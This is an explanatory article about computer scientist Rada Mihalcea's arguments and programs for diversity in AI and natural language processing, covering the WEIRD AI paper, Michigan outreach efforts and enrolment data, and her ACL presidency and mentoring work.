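# Rada Mihalcea on diversity and inclusion in AI and natural language processing

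## Her argument that who builds AI matters

Rada Mihalcea is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works on natural language processing (NLP), the building of programs that analyse and produce human language, from machine translation to the large language models behind chatbots. She directs the university's AI Lab, which opened in 1988. The University of Michigan's *Shaping the future of AI* puts the lab's size at over 25 faculty and research staff and nearly 100 doctoral students. Between 2018 and 2022 she served as vice-president, president and then past president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international scientific society for NLP, which runs the field's leading conferences. She comes from Romania and holds doctorates in computer science and linguistics, as the IEEE Computer Society notes. In 2019 she received the Sarah Goddard Power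 award for her contributions to diversity in science.

Mihalcea argues that AI serves and represents people badly when few kinds of people build it. She has made this case about women, who are scarce in her profession, and, with co-authors, about the many cultures that have little part in AI research. She has also acted on it through programs that aim to bring underrepresented groups into computing and keep them there, which computer scientists call broadening participation. People dispute whether such programs change who takes part, and whether such a change would alter the values of AI systems.

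### How many women work in AI

The most recent large count comes from LinkedIn, which in 2026 analysed roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Women held 27 percent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 percent at other companies (Carrier Management, 2026). They held 13 percent of executive posts in the AI industry and about 19 percent in other sectors. According to The Persistent, LinkedIn counts a firm as an AI company when at least a tenth of its jobs are explicitly AI-related, so the 31 percent figure would include data scientists at a bank, for example.

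In *Meet the woman doing groundbreaking AI research at U-M* (2024), a WXYZ Detroit television interview with Mihalcea, the reporter said that women fill only 26 percent of data and AI positions. That figure comes from a 2020 World Economic Forum report. In the LinkedIn research, *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (Burleigh, 2026) coincidentally gives the same percentage for women's share of people hired in 2025 into jobs that require AI skills, compared with 50 percent in other roles. Because the first figure covers people already in post and the second covers new hires, the match is not evidence that nothing changed in six years.

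The World Economic Forum (2025) published a series that is a better guide to the trend. Among LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills, the share of women rose from 23.5 percent in 2018 to 29.4 percent in early 2025, and over five years the gender gap narrowed in 74 of the 75 economies with data. LinkedIn's researchers also think that women under-report these skills on their profiles, so the true share may be higher, and part of the rise could come from women becoming more willing to list skills they already had. A fair reading is that the share is somewhat under a third and rising slowly.

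### What she has said in public

In the March 2024 WXYZ interview, the reporter asked Mihalcea whether she saw as many women as men in her classes. "No, I wish," she answered, and said that the lack of diversity in computer science is even worse in AI. She said "we really need everyone at the table" because the technology affects everyone. Later she called representation "mandatory" for designing tools that help more than one segment of the population.

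She also said that women were the first to work in computing and lost their place as men came to dominate the field. She sees the same thing happening in AI because it is lucrative: "a lot of people want in, and some people are pushed out." If she is right, keeping students in the field until they finish is as much of a problem as recruiting them, and a lack of interest among women explains little.

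Her argument also has roots in her research. In a January 2018 interview with Tara Chklovski, who ran a series on AI for children and families, Mihalcea described software that infers from people's writing what they care about, such as family, friends, achievement or religion. Her group then looked at how those values show up in daily behaviour and compared people in the United States with people in India. This work gives her good reason to ask which group's values a language program has learned. She also advised children to choose problems they feel connected to, and said she would not apply AI to politics herself because it doesn't interest her. She warned them against mistaking a symptom for a problem, as when somebody mops water off a kitchen counter while the pipe underneath has burst. She was talking about motivation and training and made no point about staffing, but her advice could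 easily be extended to suggest that people who live with a problem are more likely to know its cause.

By the autumn of 2024, her emphasis had shifted to culture. The title of her October lecture at Harvard, *Why AI is W.E.I.R.D and shouldn’t be this way* (2024), uses an acronym from psychology that stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. In the abstract, she wrote that many models and the datasets behind them reflect a small fraction of humanity, and that the gaps are worst in commonsense and contextual knowledge, which people in a place take for granted and seldom write down. The abstract covers models and data but doesn't mention the makeup of the workforce.

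In an April 2025 post, Mihalcea (2025) wrote that AI could advance by "involving a wider range of people in its development", just as humans got better by learning across cultures and generations. A few weeks later she gave a keynote in Albuquerque at NAACL, the ACL's conference for the Americas, whose special theme was NLP in a multicultural world. She said the talk was about learning from many cultures as "a key to the success of NLP", and predicted that this would lead to better systems and a more innovative research community. In another post she said the talk reflected a lifelong passion for cultures and languages. Her prediction about innovation goes beyond the television interview, where she spoke only of the people the tools would serve.

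### For everyone, with everyone, by everyone

*Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the argument. Mihalcea and her colleagues posted a first version in October 2024, twelve days before the Harvard lecture, and presented the paper the following February at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in a track for senior members. It is a position paper that draws on other people's results and reports no new experiments. Its ten authors have ties by birth or residence to twelve countries, including Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Mexico, Romania and Uruguay. Mihalcea co-led the paper with Oana Ignat of Santa Clara University, whose research group works on AI that performs well across cultures, languages and income levels.

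The psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined "WEIRD" in 2010 to describe the narrow populations that their discipline studies. Mihalcea and colleagues borrow the term to argue that few kinds of people develop AI and few kinds benefit from it, though they acknowledge in a footnote that its five adjectives do not fit AI exactly.

Mihalcea and colleagues' slogan has three parts, and they want all three. AI *for* everyone performs evenly across groups, and its makers test it in ways that would reveal if it did not. AI *with* everyone uses data from many places, labeled by people from many places. AI *by* everyone has developers from many backgrounds. A company with its whole staff in one city could achieve much of "for" and "with" by buying text from sixty countries, paying local people to rate the answers and testing the product in each market, but this would do nothing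 about "by".

They then describe five areas where this narrowness enters AI, beginning with data. Developers collect most training material by scraping the web, which leaves out people with little or no internet access, who make up 37 percent of the world's population by the paper's figure. Some communities hardly write their language. Annotators then label or rate examples used to train or test AI systems. A 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, a popular online marketplace for such work, found that 75 percent of the workers were in the United States and 16 percent in India. Developers also use existing models to label new data, so a Western slant in one generation of models passes to the next. The paper cites two image datasets, MaRVL and CVQA, as examples of better practice. Their makers had native speakers choose the concepts, questions and pictures.

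In the second area, models, the paper usefully distinguishes *knowledge bias* from *alignment bias*. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from bulk data. If the data contain little about Rwandan weddings, the model will know little about them, which is knowledge bias. Alignment bias enters during alignment, a later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves and which preferences it follows. Mihalcea and colleagues liken alignment to a retriever that governs what comes out of the stored knowledge. A model might know a great deal about arranged marriage, for instance, and still treat it in every answer as a predicament to escape from. More text about arranged marriage might do little to correct this. The model would need to learn from different judgments about what makes a good answer, which means collecting preferences from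 people in many cultures. Because those people will disagree, Mihalcea and colleagues suggest pluralistic alignment, which is training or designing a model to serve several differing sets of values instead of one. They offer it as a research direction and do not say how a model should choose when the sets conflict.

Evaluation comes next, because a test that covers only Western material cannot reveal failures elsewhere. Reading-comprehension tests may be written as if everyone knows the same books. The authors say that even the standard tests for bias in language models are based on Western norms. In their hypothetical example, a developer named Aarav takes an AI teaching tool to Indian villages after it has scored well on measures of individual achievement and competition, but pupils used to working in groups get little from it. Benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models,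 mostly cover English and a few other widely used languages and leave out languages with no written form, including sign languages.

The fourth area, incentives, is discussed below along with money. The fifth is people. A few countries dominate AI research, and the authors argue that good intentions are a poor safeguard because "our limited experiences can blind us to biases" against the communities a developer means to help. They illustrate this with a health app for a rural Nigerian community that mistakes ordinary heat rashes for serious disease because nobody consulted local clinicians or patients. They call for equal research partnerships with communities and a willingness to consider not building a system at all. They also praise volunteer networks such as Masakhane and Black in AI for their mentoring.

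The paper gives less evidence in its discussion of people than in its discussion of data. For the claim that diverse developers produce innovation that meets the needs of different cultures, it cites only a general work on diversity by Scott Page (2010) and no study that compares AI teams. The discussion also focuses on cultures and countries and hardly mentions women, who are the subject of the television interview. Evidence about culture does not automatically apply to gender. A Nigerian clinician knows things about Nigerian patients that a developer in California does not, but it would take a separate argument to show that a woman engineer in California knows things her male colleague does not, and that this knowledge bears on the system they are building.

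### The boy who asked for a role model

Mihalcea and colleagues include six short vignettes in the paper, each about an invented person or company. The most telling is about Petru, an eleven-year-old in Romania who asks an AI system for examples of male role models. It confidently offers Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist dictator whom Romanians overthrew in 1989, on the grounds that he "played a significant role" in the country's history and that his regime "had a lasting impact".

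Both of those grounds are true, but the system wrongly treats a prominent man as an admirable one, an error that someone with no feel for Romania might make. Mihalcea and colleagues describe it as a conflict between an outsider's perspective and an insider's. Their distinction allows two explanations. Perhaps the training data held so little about Romania that Ceaușescu was one of the few Romanian men it covered in any depth, which would be knowledge bias. Or the data may have covered many others, as well as what Ceaușescu did, but the model's alignment didn't account for what a Romanian parent would want a child to hear. The vignette doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two call for different remedies.

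The vignette also does not settle who has to be involved in building AI. Any Romanian adult would catch the mistake at a glance, and that adult could be an engineer, a paid annotator or a tester who spends one afternoon with the product. Annotators and testers come under AI "with" everyone. The case for a Romanian engineer has to be that she would think to check before anyone complained, or would have the authority to delay a release. That is plausible, but the vignette gives no evidence for it. The vignettes are illustrations rather than data, and the authors do not name the model or say how often it gave this answer.

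### One model and many cultures

Mihalcea has returned more than once to the paper's argument from cultural evolution. It starts from Henrich's view that humans succeeded as a species less through individual intelligence than by learning from one another "over generations and across cultures". Groups in different places work out different ways of farming, healing or settling quarrels, and knowledge grows as they copy what works from each other. A very large AI model, by contrast, takes in enormous amounts of human writing and then acts as "a single 'super-human' that homogenizes and erases" whole bodies of cultural knowledge. Mihalcea and her co-authors call this an evolution dilemma, because AI is a product of human knowledge but may reduce the variety that knowledge needs to grow.

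Mihalcea and her co-authors leave mostly implicit how AI would shrink a body of knowledge. Presumably, if people in a hundred countries ask the same model the same question and get the same answer, they will have less need for local answers, and in time fewer people will know them. The co-authors cite several works on homogenisation but report no measurement of knowledge being lost this way, so for now the argument is a warning by analogy.

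Several companies build competing models, but *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of three leading models, suggests that competition offers less protection than one might hope. The audit put ten personal dilemmas to the models in seven languages, with users from ten countries, and scored 840 responses against the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. All three models leaned more individualist than the survey answers, most of all for Nigeria, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaned by almost exactly the same amount. The lean ran the other way for Japan and in dilemmas about authority at work.

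Even if the warning is right, it supports a slightly different remedy from the one Mihalcea proposes. A model built by a perfectly representative team would still be only one model. If variety is what matters, the argument supports having many developers in many countries build different systems at least as much as it supports diversifying the staff of today's few leading companies.

### Three claims inside one argument

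"Everyone at the table" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Mihalcea's argument can be a claim about fairness to the people missing from the field. Burleigh reports that the average AI job posting in LinkedIn's data offers about $177,000 a year, compared with roughly $80,000 for the typical posting elsewhere. If universities and employers push capable women out of that work, they wrong those women even if all-male teams write flawless code. The claim does need evidence that they do this. Workforce shares alone cannot provide it, because a low share could also come from few women applying. Burleigh notes that women view AI more negatively than men do and are 22 percent less likely to use it regularly at work, which lends some support to the explanation Mihalcea rejects, that women are less interested. But Burleigh thinks this scepticism does not explain the whole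 gap, since women's share drops further in the jobs with the most pay and influence.

The argument can also be that a wider range of builders makes tools that work for a wider range of users. But better data or better testing might produce the same improvement with the same staff. In the WXYZ interview, the reporter said that many biases go back to a lack of diversity, but the supporting remark, from Mihalcea's colleague Sindhu Kutty, was that researchers can trace a model's biases to the data its makers fed it. Kutty's point is sound, but it is about data rather than who builds the model. The University of Michigan's *When AI Meets Poverty*, an article on a white paper to which Mihalcea and eleven others contributed, also leaves the claim about builders unsupported. In it, another contributor, Minal Patel, says that AI could help people find their way through health insurance and financial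 aid only if its designers work with those who have to use these services. This supports consulting users, which a team of any makeup could do.

The claim can also be about values. A system may make no factual errors for anyone and still favor one group's idea of how to live. The individualist lean in the 2026 audit is an example, since no answer to a dilemma about marriage is simply incorrect. The builders' backgrounds seem most likely to matter here, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer, and people tend not to notice the assumptions they share with their colleagues. But an audit of outputs cannot separate the engineers' influence from that of English-language text or the annotators' ratings. Separating them takes experiments that vary one and hold the others constant.

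Mihalcea plainly believes all three claims, and they are compatible. But one could be wrong even if the others are right, and only the claim about fairness doesn't depend on any effect on the technology.

Fostering a diverse AI workforce is one of fifteen recommendations that she and her co-authors make in their conclusion, and they do not say it would be enough. The other fourteen concern data collection, annotation standards, model design, tests, partnerships and money. They write that economic value is among the largest root causes of AI development, and that developers expect lower profits from small or poor groups of users. In the vignette for this area, Maria runs a small technology company in Romania and wants to build an assistant for daily chores. She can design it for Romania and its neighbours, whose values are closer to her own, or for the United States and Western Europe, where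 customers have more to spend. Maria is the kind of builder they ask for in the rest of the paper, but she has a financial reason to serve the same users that everybody else already serves. They want governments and philanthropies to make up the difference in investment, and they concede that a country that spends on such causes may fall behind one that does not.

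## Programs for women and beginners in computing at Michigan

Mihalcea had been trying for years to change who enters computing when she wrote about WEIRD AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Rada Mihalcea receives Distinguished Faculty Achievement Award*, she "spearheaded" four programs there, though colleagues share the work and have taken over some of it. The programs aim to recruit students and keep them until they finish.

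### What the programs do

Girls Encoded is the broadest of the four. According to its University of Michigan page, it aims to recruit women into the computer science department and retain them until they graduate. Mihalcea, Laura Burdick and others run the program, which holds workshops for high school students and sponsors student-led projects with the same aims. In *Girls Encoded!* (2016), Dearborn Public Schools in Michigan advertised one early event to families, a five-dollar day of hands-on activities, lab tours, a student panel and lunch. Mihalcea wanted to change what teenagers think computer science is. "This field isn't only for men and isn't only about programming," she said in an interview quoted in the University of Michigan's *A champion for women in computer science* (2018).

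She also started Women in Computing, a seminar series that brings well-known women researchers to campus to present their work and meet faculty and students. The visits usually include a roundtable for students. Maggie Makar now organises the series.

Discover Computer Science is a two-credit course for students who are curious about the subject but have no formal programming experience. Its instructors have included Mihalcea and Burdick. Students learn to write code, look at uses of computing in other disciplines, hear from older students and people in industry, and interview graduate students. Women make up 70 percent of the course's students, according to the University of Michigan's 2023–24 report on diversity in computer science and engineering. About a quarter of computing majors are women. The department does not report how many women who take the course go on to major in computer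 science.

The fourth program, Explore Computer Science Research, gives undergraduates a research project to work on and present at the end of the year. It took 20 students in 2023–24, and Mihalcea organised it with Andrew Lee, Aylin Gunal, Rachel Germaine and others.

The university honoured her for this work with the Carol Hollenshead Award in 2018 and the Sarah Goddard Power Award in 2019. The awards recognise her effort but are not evidence that the programs changed who studies computing.

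### Women's share of Michigan's computing students

Women made up 23.7 percent of Michigan's computing majors in fall 2021 (651 of 2,752) and 26.5 percent in winter 2024 (893 of 3,364). Part of that rise is seasonal, because the share tends to be higher in winter than in the fall before it. In fall 2023 it was 25.6 percent.

Degrees are less encouraging. Michigan offers a computer science major in its engineering college and another in its college of literature, science and the arts. Added together, they give these totals:

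| Academic year | Computer science degrees | Degrees to women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 942 | 226 | 24.0% |
| 2021–22 | 1,058 | 238 | 22.5% |
| 2022–23 | 1,199 | 316 | 26.4% |
| 2023–24 | 1,219 | 302 | 24.8% |

The department reports 25.02 percent for the last year because it averaged the two majors' percentages without weighting them by size. With either method, the share rose and fell with no clear trend. Degrees lag enrolment by several years, so the growth in women's enrolment may not have affected degrees by 2024.

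The department also estimated how many women it loses by comparing women in the introductory courses of 2020–21 with women finishing a required theory course two years later. It found a drop of 27.75 percent, which it describes as one woman in three, though it is closer to one in four. The comparison uses two surveys of different students, and some people who take a first programming course never intend to major.

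Too much else changed at the same time to credit Mihalcea's programs with the rise in enrolment. The department runs a separate retention program, whose stated goal in the University of Michigan's *Computing CARES* is a more diverse student population and a better climate for everyone. Its staff train teaching assistants and change how the large early courses work. In fall 2022 the department dropped the minimum grade average for declaring one of the two computer science majors. A year later it began admitting most majors as first-year students, under a model that caps their number and gives the department more control over the composition of the class. Women's share of all Michigan undergraduates also rose, from 51 percent in fall 2021 to 53 percent in fall 2023 by the University of Michigan's count, a gain of about two points, roughly the same as in computing.

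Women's share of computer science enrolment also rose nationally, from 20.7 percent in 2020 to 23.3 percent in 2024, in a fixed group of North American departments that the Computing Research Association surveys every year. That is close to Michigan's increase. Michigan's share is higher than the national average, but much of the lead comes from its arts and sciences major, which is 29.3 percent women, compared with 24.1 percent for the engineering major.

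The research program is also small. Even if all 20 of its students in 2023–24 had been women who would otherwise have left computing, the program would have raised women's share in winter 2024 only from 26.1 to 26.5 percent. Several years of such gains would add up, but nobody could detect them in figures that vary this much for other reasons. A fair test would follow applicants to the program and compare those who got a place with similar applicants who did not.

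### Why women are scarce in computing

Women's share of US computer science degrees peaked at around 40 percent in the 1970s, according to Michigan's report, but federal degree counts show a peak of about 37 percent in the mid-1980s. The report says the share then fell to the low teens and recovered to around 20 percent in most departments.

The long decline fits the explanation Mihalcea gave WXYZ Detroit, that men crowd women out of a field once it becomes lucrative, but it also fits others. Connecticut Public (2014) instead attributes the decline to companies marketing early home computers almost entirely to men and boys. In the 1990s, the researcher Jane Margolis interviewed hundreds of computer science students at Carnegie Mellon University and found that families were much more likely to buy a computer for a son than for a daughter, even when the daughter was very interested. Those boys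 would have arrived at college with years of practice.

Recent enrolment figures fit poorly with a simple version of Mihalcea's account, in which money draws men into computing and pushes women out. If that were so, women's share should fall during a boom. But in the fixed group of departments tracked by the Computing Research Association, women's share rose between 2020 and 2024 while total computer science enrolment grew by about a third. When the boom ended in 2025, total enrolment fell 4.1 percent and the number of women fell 6 percent. Her account may still be right about hiring, promotion and pay, which enrolment figures do not measure.

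The rival explanation is that women and men choose differently because they want different things from their work. In *Can Curricular Reform Close the STEM Gender Gap?*, Long and Takahashi (2026) cite studies finding that women on average put more weight on work that helps others, and that differences in what people want from a job affect their choice of major. They also cite differences in what students know when they arrive. At the college they studied, 17 percent of men and 11 percent of women planned on admission to major in computer science, so part of the gap existed before any professor could have driven students away.

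Women have also described discouragement directly. Happe and Buhnova (2021) surveyed 139 women about their path towards software engineering, including some who had dropped out and were trying to return, and concluded that the frustrations they described all seemed preventable. But because the survey covered only women, we can't use it to judge whether men meet the same frustrations. Alvarado and Dodds (2010), in *Women in CS*, surveyed both sexes at Harvey Mudd College, a small science and engineering college in California. Among students who had considered computer science and chosen something else, 28 percent of women and 31 percent of men named not fitting in, or discomfort with the culture, as an important reason. An unwelcoming culture was a real problem there, but by this measure it put off men as much as women.

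The two explanations are hard to separate because interests have causes. A girl whose brother got the family computer may honestly say at eighteen that programming doesn't interest her. Alvarado and Dodds thought women at their college weren't interested in computer science because they didn't really understand what it was. If they were right, better information could change women's choices, and Mihalcea's workshops and beginners' course would make sense even if her history of the field is wrong.

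### The course reform at Harvey Mudd

In 2006 Harvey Mudd's computer science department tried to change those choices by replacing its required first-year introductory course. The old course taught Java and concentrated on one technical style of programming, while the new one used Python and showed what computing can do in science and engineering. It opened with exercises in a language the faculty had invented for the purpose, so nobody had a head start. A placement test put experienced students in a separate section, where they would not intimidate beginners. The department also offered about ten students a year a research job after their first year, and paid for trips to the Grace Hopper Celebration, a large conference for women in computing.

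Alvarado and Dodds, who taught at the college, compared the three entering classes before the change with the three after it. The share of women who majored in computer science rose from 10 of 186 to 33 of 210. The increase is large, but a before-and-after count cannot rule out some other cause, such as a better job market.

Long and Takahashi's study has a stronger design. They do not name the college, but the reform they describe is the one at Harvey Mudd. Using records for about 3,100 students who entered between 2000 and 2016, they compared the change among women with the change among men in the same classes, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Anything that affects both sexes equally, like a hiring boom, cancels out. They estimate that the reform raised women's probability of majoring in computer science by 12.1 percentage points relative to men, from a starting point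 of about 8 percent. A national campaign aimed at women would not cancel out, so they also checked the national figures. Nationally, women's share of computer science degrees was lower for students who entered in 2016 than for those who entered in 2000, while at the college it rose steeply.

They found no sign that women's grades or graduation rates suffered. Men's average grades rose slightly after the reform.

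The study also bears on whether computing loses women who want to be in it. Before 2006, women who arrived planning to major in computer science were 22.9 percentage points less likely to do so than men with the same plan. The reform raised their chances by 27.6 percentage points relative to those men, which closed the gap. This is the best evidence available for the broad claim that computing discourages women who are already interested. It gives less support to Mihalcea's particular version, because the reform changed the teaching and worked without requiring a fall in pay or in the number of men competing for places. The redesigned course also emphasised the usefulness of computing to society, an approach that the research on differing preferences would support.

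Long and Takahashi's own numbers leave room to doubt their conclusion that retention explains most of the overall effect. Only about 11 percent of the women arrived planning to major in computer science, so a gain of 27.6 points among them accounts for roughly 3 points of the 12.1-point gain for all women. When Long and Takahashi hold students' intended majors constant, the estimate falls to 5.4 points. They attribute the drop to the weak response of students who had other plans. But women's share of prospective computer science majors also rose, from between 15 and 20 percent to over 30 percent, and it seems likely that a good part of the effect came from more women arriving with plans to major in the subject. Perhaps the college's reputation had spread, in which case recruitment mattered at least as much as retention.

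The study also cannot show which part of the package worked. Long and Takahashi play down the conference trips because, by their count, only about five women went each year. But Alvarado and Dodds report that 12 first-year women went in 2007 and 22 in 2008, at a college that enrolled 210 women in three years. The trips may therefore have contributed more than the later study suggests, although surveys taken afterward showed no significant average increase in the desire to major in computer science.

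The early research jobs are the closest match to Mihalcea's research program. Of the computer science majors who had held one, 67 percent of the women (ten people) and 25 percent of the men (three people) said it influenced their choice. These numbers are small, and people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. The closest support for her seminar series comes from studies that Long and Takahashi cite, in which contact with women instructors, role models or advisers made women more likely to choose scientific and technical subjects and stay in them. Long and Takahashi warn that such programs add to the workload of women faculty, who already do more of this service than men.

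Relative to men, women became 9 percentage points less likely to go straight to graduate school after the reform, and more likely to take well-paid jobs. Mihalcea wants more women to go on to graduate study and research careers, but a course that recruits majors may not achieve that by itself.

All of this comes from one college with around 200 students in each class, where everyone takes the same first course. At Michigan, Discover Computer Science is optional and leads into a department with more than 3,000 majors. The university's closest counterpart to the reform is Computing CARES, because its staff work on the courses that all majors take. The case for Mihalcea's programs is that they resemble parts of a package that worked elsewhere.

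### Fairness and the law

Some people object that a public university should not favour one sex. A boy from a school with no programming classes needs an introduction to computing as much as a girl from the same school does, but a program called Girls Encoded does not seem open to him.

In 2006 Michigan voters approved, by 58 percent to 42, an amendment to the state constitution that forbids public universities to discriminate against anyone, or grant anyone preferential treatment, on the basis of race, sex, colour, ethnicity or national origin. The University of Michigan's computer science department takes this to mean that it cannot limit a program to members of one group, but can run programs intended to improve the experience of underrepresented groups as long as anyone may join.

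Mihalcea's programs follow that rule. Girls Encoded events are open to all students, "regardless of gender", according to the program's page. Discover Computer Science is the least open to the objection, because it is for people of either sex who have no programming experience. The course ended up 70 percent women, but it excluded no one and gave all its students the same teaching.

Formally opening the programs to everyone does not fully answer the objection. The 2016 school notice described the Girls Encoded event as one for high school girls, and a boy who read it would probably have stayed at home. How much this matters depends on whether places are scarce. Another listener at a lecture takes nothing from anyone else, but a research program with 20 places has to turn people away once it is full. Scarcity matters more because the department caps the number of majors, so any program that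 helps one student into the major may keep another out. Harvey Mudd, which is private and outside the Michigan ban, restricted its conference trips to women after the first year. Its new introductory course is much easier to defend, because every student took it and men's results did not suffer.

The student group gEECS, for women in electrical engineering and computer science at Michigan, invited "female and non-binary students" from middle and high schools to a virtual reality workshop on campus in November 2025. Mihalcea does not run that program, but a critic could fairly ask how far a university that supports such a group is responsible for whom the group invites.

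Since 2025, both the federal government and the University of Michigan have retreated from diversity programs. The Girls Encoded page was still online in July 2026, with its two aims and its promise of openness, but that does not show what the program's budget is or how many events it still holds. Nationally, the number of women studying computer science fell in 2025, but so did the number of men, and the drop is not evidence that the retreat from diversity programs caused it.

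## The ACL presidency and mentoring across borders

The Michigan programs mostly reach students at or near one American university. Mihalcea has also worked through the ACL on access to NLP worldwide, first as an officer of the society and then as one of several organizers of mentoring open to students in any country.

### What an ACL president can do

Zhao (2018) announced in *ACL 2018 Election Results* that members had elected Mihalcea vice-president-elect, starting in January 2019. Under ACL's *Updated Constitution*, the holder of that post moves up one office a year, so she became vice-president in 2020, president in 2021 and past president in 2022.

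An ACL president has limited power. She chairs the Executive Committee for a year, but the full committee sets conference fees, fills posts and creates new committees. In 2021 it had 13 members, according to ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021). The president works out the agenda with the secretary and asks for a vote when a discussion nears agreement. Only the treasurer can sign contracts, as ACL's *Officer Duties* explains. The president's largest practical job is to start organizing the following year's conference, including choosing its chairs. For Mihalcea, that was ACL 2022 in Dublin.

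She may have had a longer influence through the Nominating Committee, where past presidents serve for three years alongside six fellows, the society's most honoured researchers. The committee proposes most candidates for office and recommends new fellows.

### Inclusion measures from her years in office

The ACL keeps a partial list of the Executive Committee's votes. These are the main ones on inclusion from 2019 to 2022:

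| Date | Her office | Decision | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Vice-president-elect | Recognized EquiCL, an interest group on equity | Marine Carpuat, Aline Villavicencio and Zeerak Waseem were its officers in 2021 |
| March 2020 | Vice-president | Approved a diversity and inclusion budget for ACL 2020 | No individual named |
| April 2021 | President | Created an ethics committee | Karën Fort, Min-Yen Kan and Yulia Tsvetkov became its chairs |
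| August 2021 | President | Asked for more diverse nominations of fellows | Iryna Gurevych brought the issue to the committee |
| November 2021 | President | Set up a group to work out a policy for authors who change their names | No individual named; the policy passed in 2023 |
| August 2022 | Past president | Told those choosing the editors of its paper-reviewing system to balance gender, region and type of employer | No individual named |

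These records don't list Mihalcea as the author of any measure. She deserves a share of the credit because she belonged to the committee that passed them and chaired it in 2021, but other people proposed or ran the best-documented measures. The society had also already begun this work in 2016, when the Executive accepted in principle seven recommendations on equity and diversity in August and adopted an anti-harassment policy two months later. By 2021 the society had an equity director, Natalie Schluter.

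The vote on fellows is the easiest to follow. According to ACL's *2021Q3 Minutes* (2021), Gurevych, then vice-president-elect, presented an item on the imbalance among fellows at a meeting in July 2021. A month later the Executive asked the heads of ACL's regional chapters to encourage more diverse nominations, for example by suggesting specific names. It also asked the Nominating Committee to pay attention to gender and geography, but set no target. Nominations closed barely five weeks later, on October 1. None of the eight fellows listed in ACL's *Newsletter 2021* (2021) worked in Africa or Latin America, but one round with so little notice is a poor test of the policy.

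EquiCL had 23 members in 2021, when the ACL expected to end the year with more than 7,000. EquiCL's officers spent their time supporting people who already ran diversity work at conferences, and about 30 of those people came to a discussion the group held that June.

### The 2021 presidential address

Mihalcea gave her presidential address that August, at an annual conference held entirely online. She asked the field to "stop chasing accuracy numbers" and said that "there is more to natural language processing than state of the art results", according to Meedan's *From ACL 2021 with love*, a post by one of her doctoral students. She complained that the field's benchmarks overlook serious faults in neural networks, which nearly all current systems use: their output is hard to explain, they pick up biases, and they use a great deal of energy. The much shorter *ACL 2021 Highlights* also describes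 the address as a case for evaluation beyond accuracy.

The student also quotes an anonymous respondent to a survey from Mihalcea's research, who thought the main harm NLP was doing was "putting more money in less hands". The student connects this to the cost of training the largest models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which universities could not afford, leaving that research to big technology companies. The point about cost seems to be the student's own, and a student is unlikely to criticize an adviser's speech in a post like this.

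Mihalcea raised biases in the models, but neither account mentions her discussing who works in NLP. Mona Diab addressed diversity in the field more directly on a panel about energy use at the same conference. She argued that efficient models, which other researchers can easily reproduce, would open the field to a broader and more diverse group of people.

### Mentoring online

Mihalcea's part in the ACL's mentoring program is much clearer. ACL's *Apply to be a Mentee* (2021) is dated July 21, during her year as president and eleven days before the conference opened. Conferences already offered one-off mentoring sessions, but the organizers wanted a year-round program that students could use without travelling.

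The ACL Year-Round Mentorship holds free panels on Zoom, at hours that suit different time zones. Academics and people from industry answer questions such as how to choose a research topic, how to write a paper and whether to do a doctorate. Students at well-connected universities pick up much of this from the people around them. The program at first took only students enrolled at an institution, but it is now open to everyone. It posts recordings of its sessions on YouTube. Mihalcea is one of seven current organizers, with Zhijing Jin, Oana Ignat, Weijia Shi, Ziqiao Ma, Mohit Bansal and V. Prabhakaran.

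The ACL says the program has more than 2,500 members and has had over 100 speakers. That is a lot for a program run by a handful of researchers with other jobs. But membership is free, and we can't tell from these figures how many members attend the panels, where they live, or how many later publish a paper or start a doctorate. Panels are also a limited form of mentoring, because a speaker can explain how to write a paper to hundreds of people at once but can't read all their drafts.

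The AI Explorers Program gives more intensive support to fewer people. *University of Michigan AI Explorer Program 2026* (Ogar, 2026) describes six to nine months of mentored research, with weekly meetings, a monthly session where participants present their progress to each other, and regular attendance at the ACL panels. Applicants need strong coding skills and must intend to pursue a PhD in AI. The program prefers final-year bachelor's students and master's students. It accepts applicants from anywhere but in 2026 specifically encouraged those from Africa and Latin America. The mentors are junior faculty, postdoctoral researchers, senior doctoral students and people from industry.

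Participants should finish with a paper ready to submit, and with a CV, statement of purpose and research statement for a PhD application. Opportunities for Youth's *The AI Explorers Program* lists Mihalcea, Jin and Angana Borah, a doctoral student at Michigan, as the organizers. All three co-wrote the WEIRD paper, so the program is a fairly direct attempt to act on the paper's call for AI "by" everyone.

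It is too early to judge the results of AI Explorers. Applications were open in June 2026, so a student who started that summer would finish in December at the earliest, and PhD admissions come later. Judging the results will require comparing participants with unsuccessful applicants, as with Michigan's research program, because AI Explorers selects people who were already strong candidates.

### From Rwanda to a paper on WEIRD AI

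In 2022 Mihalcea supervised Claude Kwizera through the African Undergraduate Research Adventure (AURA), an exchange that brings undergraduates to Michigan to work in an engineering professor's laboratory for 12 weeks in the summer before their last year of study. Valeria Bertacco, another Michigan professor, organized the program. Rackham Graduate School's *Rackham Associate Dean Organizes Research Exchange Program for African Undergraduate Students* (2019) announced it as an exchange with one institute in Ethiopia, and it now also works with the University of Rwanda. Its sponsors include Michigan's engineering college, Meta and the chip designer Arm.

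Kwizera worked with another student, Bontu Fufa Balcha, on how people respond when someone expresses stress, according to the University of Michigan's *Featured Presentations*. The project description criticises health campaigns that send everyone the same message and proposes using language analysis to learn what a given population values. Two years later Kwizera and nine others co-wrote the WEIRD paper, which criticises AI on similar grounds.

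Kwizera's story shows that an undergraduate on a summer exchange can become a co-author of a widely relevant paper. It doesn't show that the exchange made the difference, because AURA had already chosen Kwizera from among its applicants, and someone that able might have found another way into research. Mihalcea also co-led the paper, so Kwizera's authorship is better evidence of a lasting collaboration with her than of a career independent of her. Kwizera is also one of 24 students in the same set of presentations, and treating the later work that is easiest to find as the program's result would mean choosing the evidence by its outcome.

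### Who publishes in NLP

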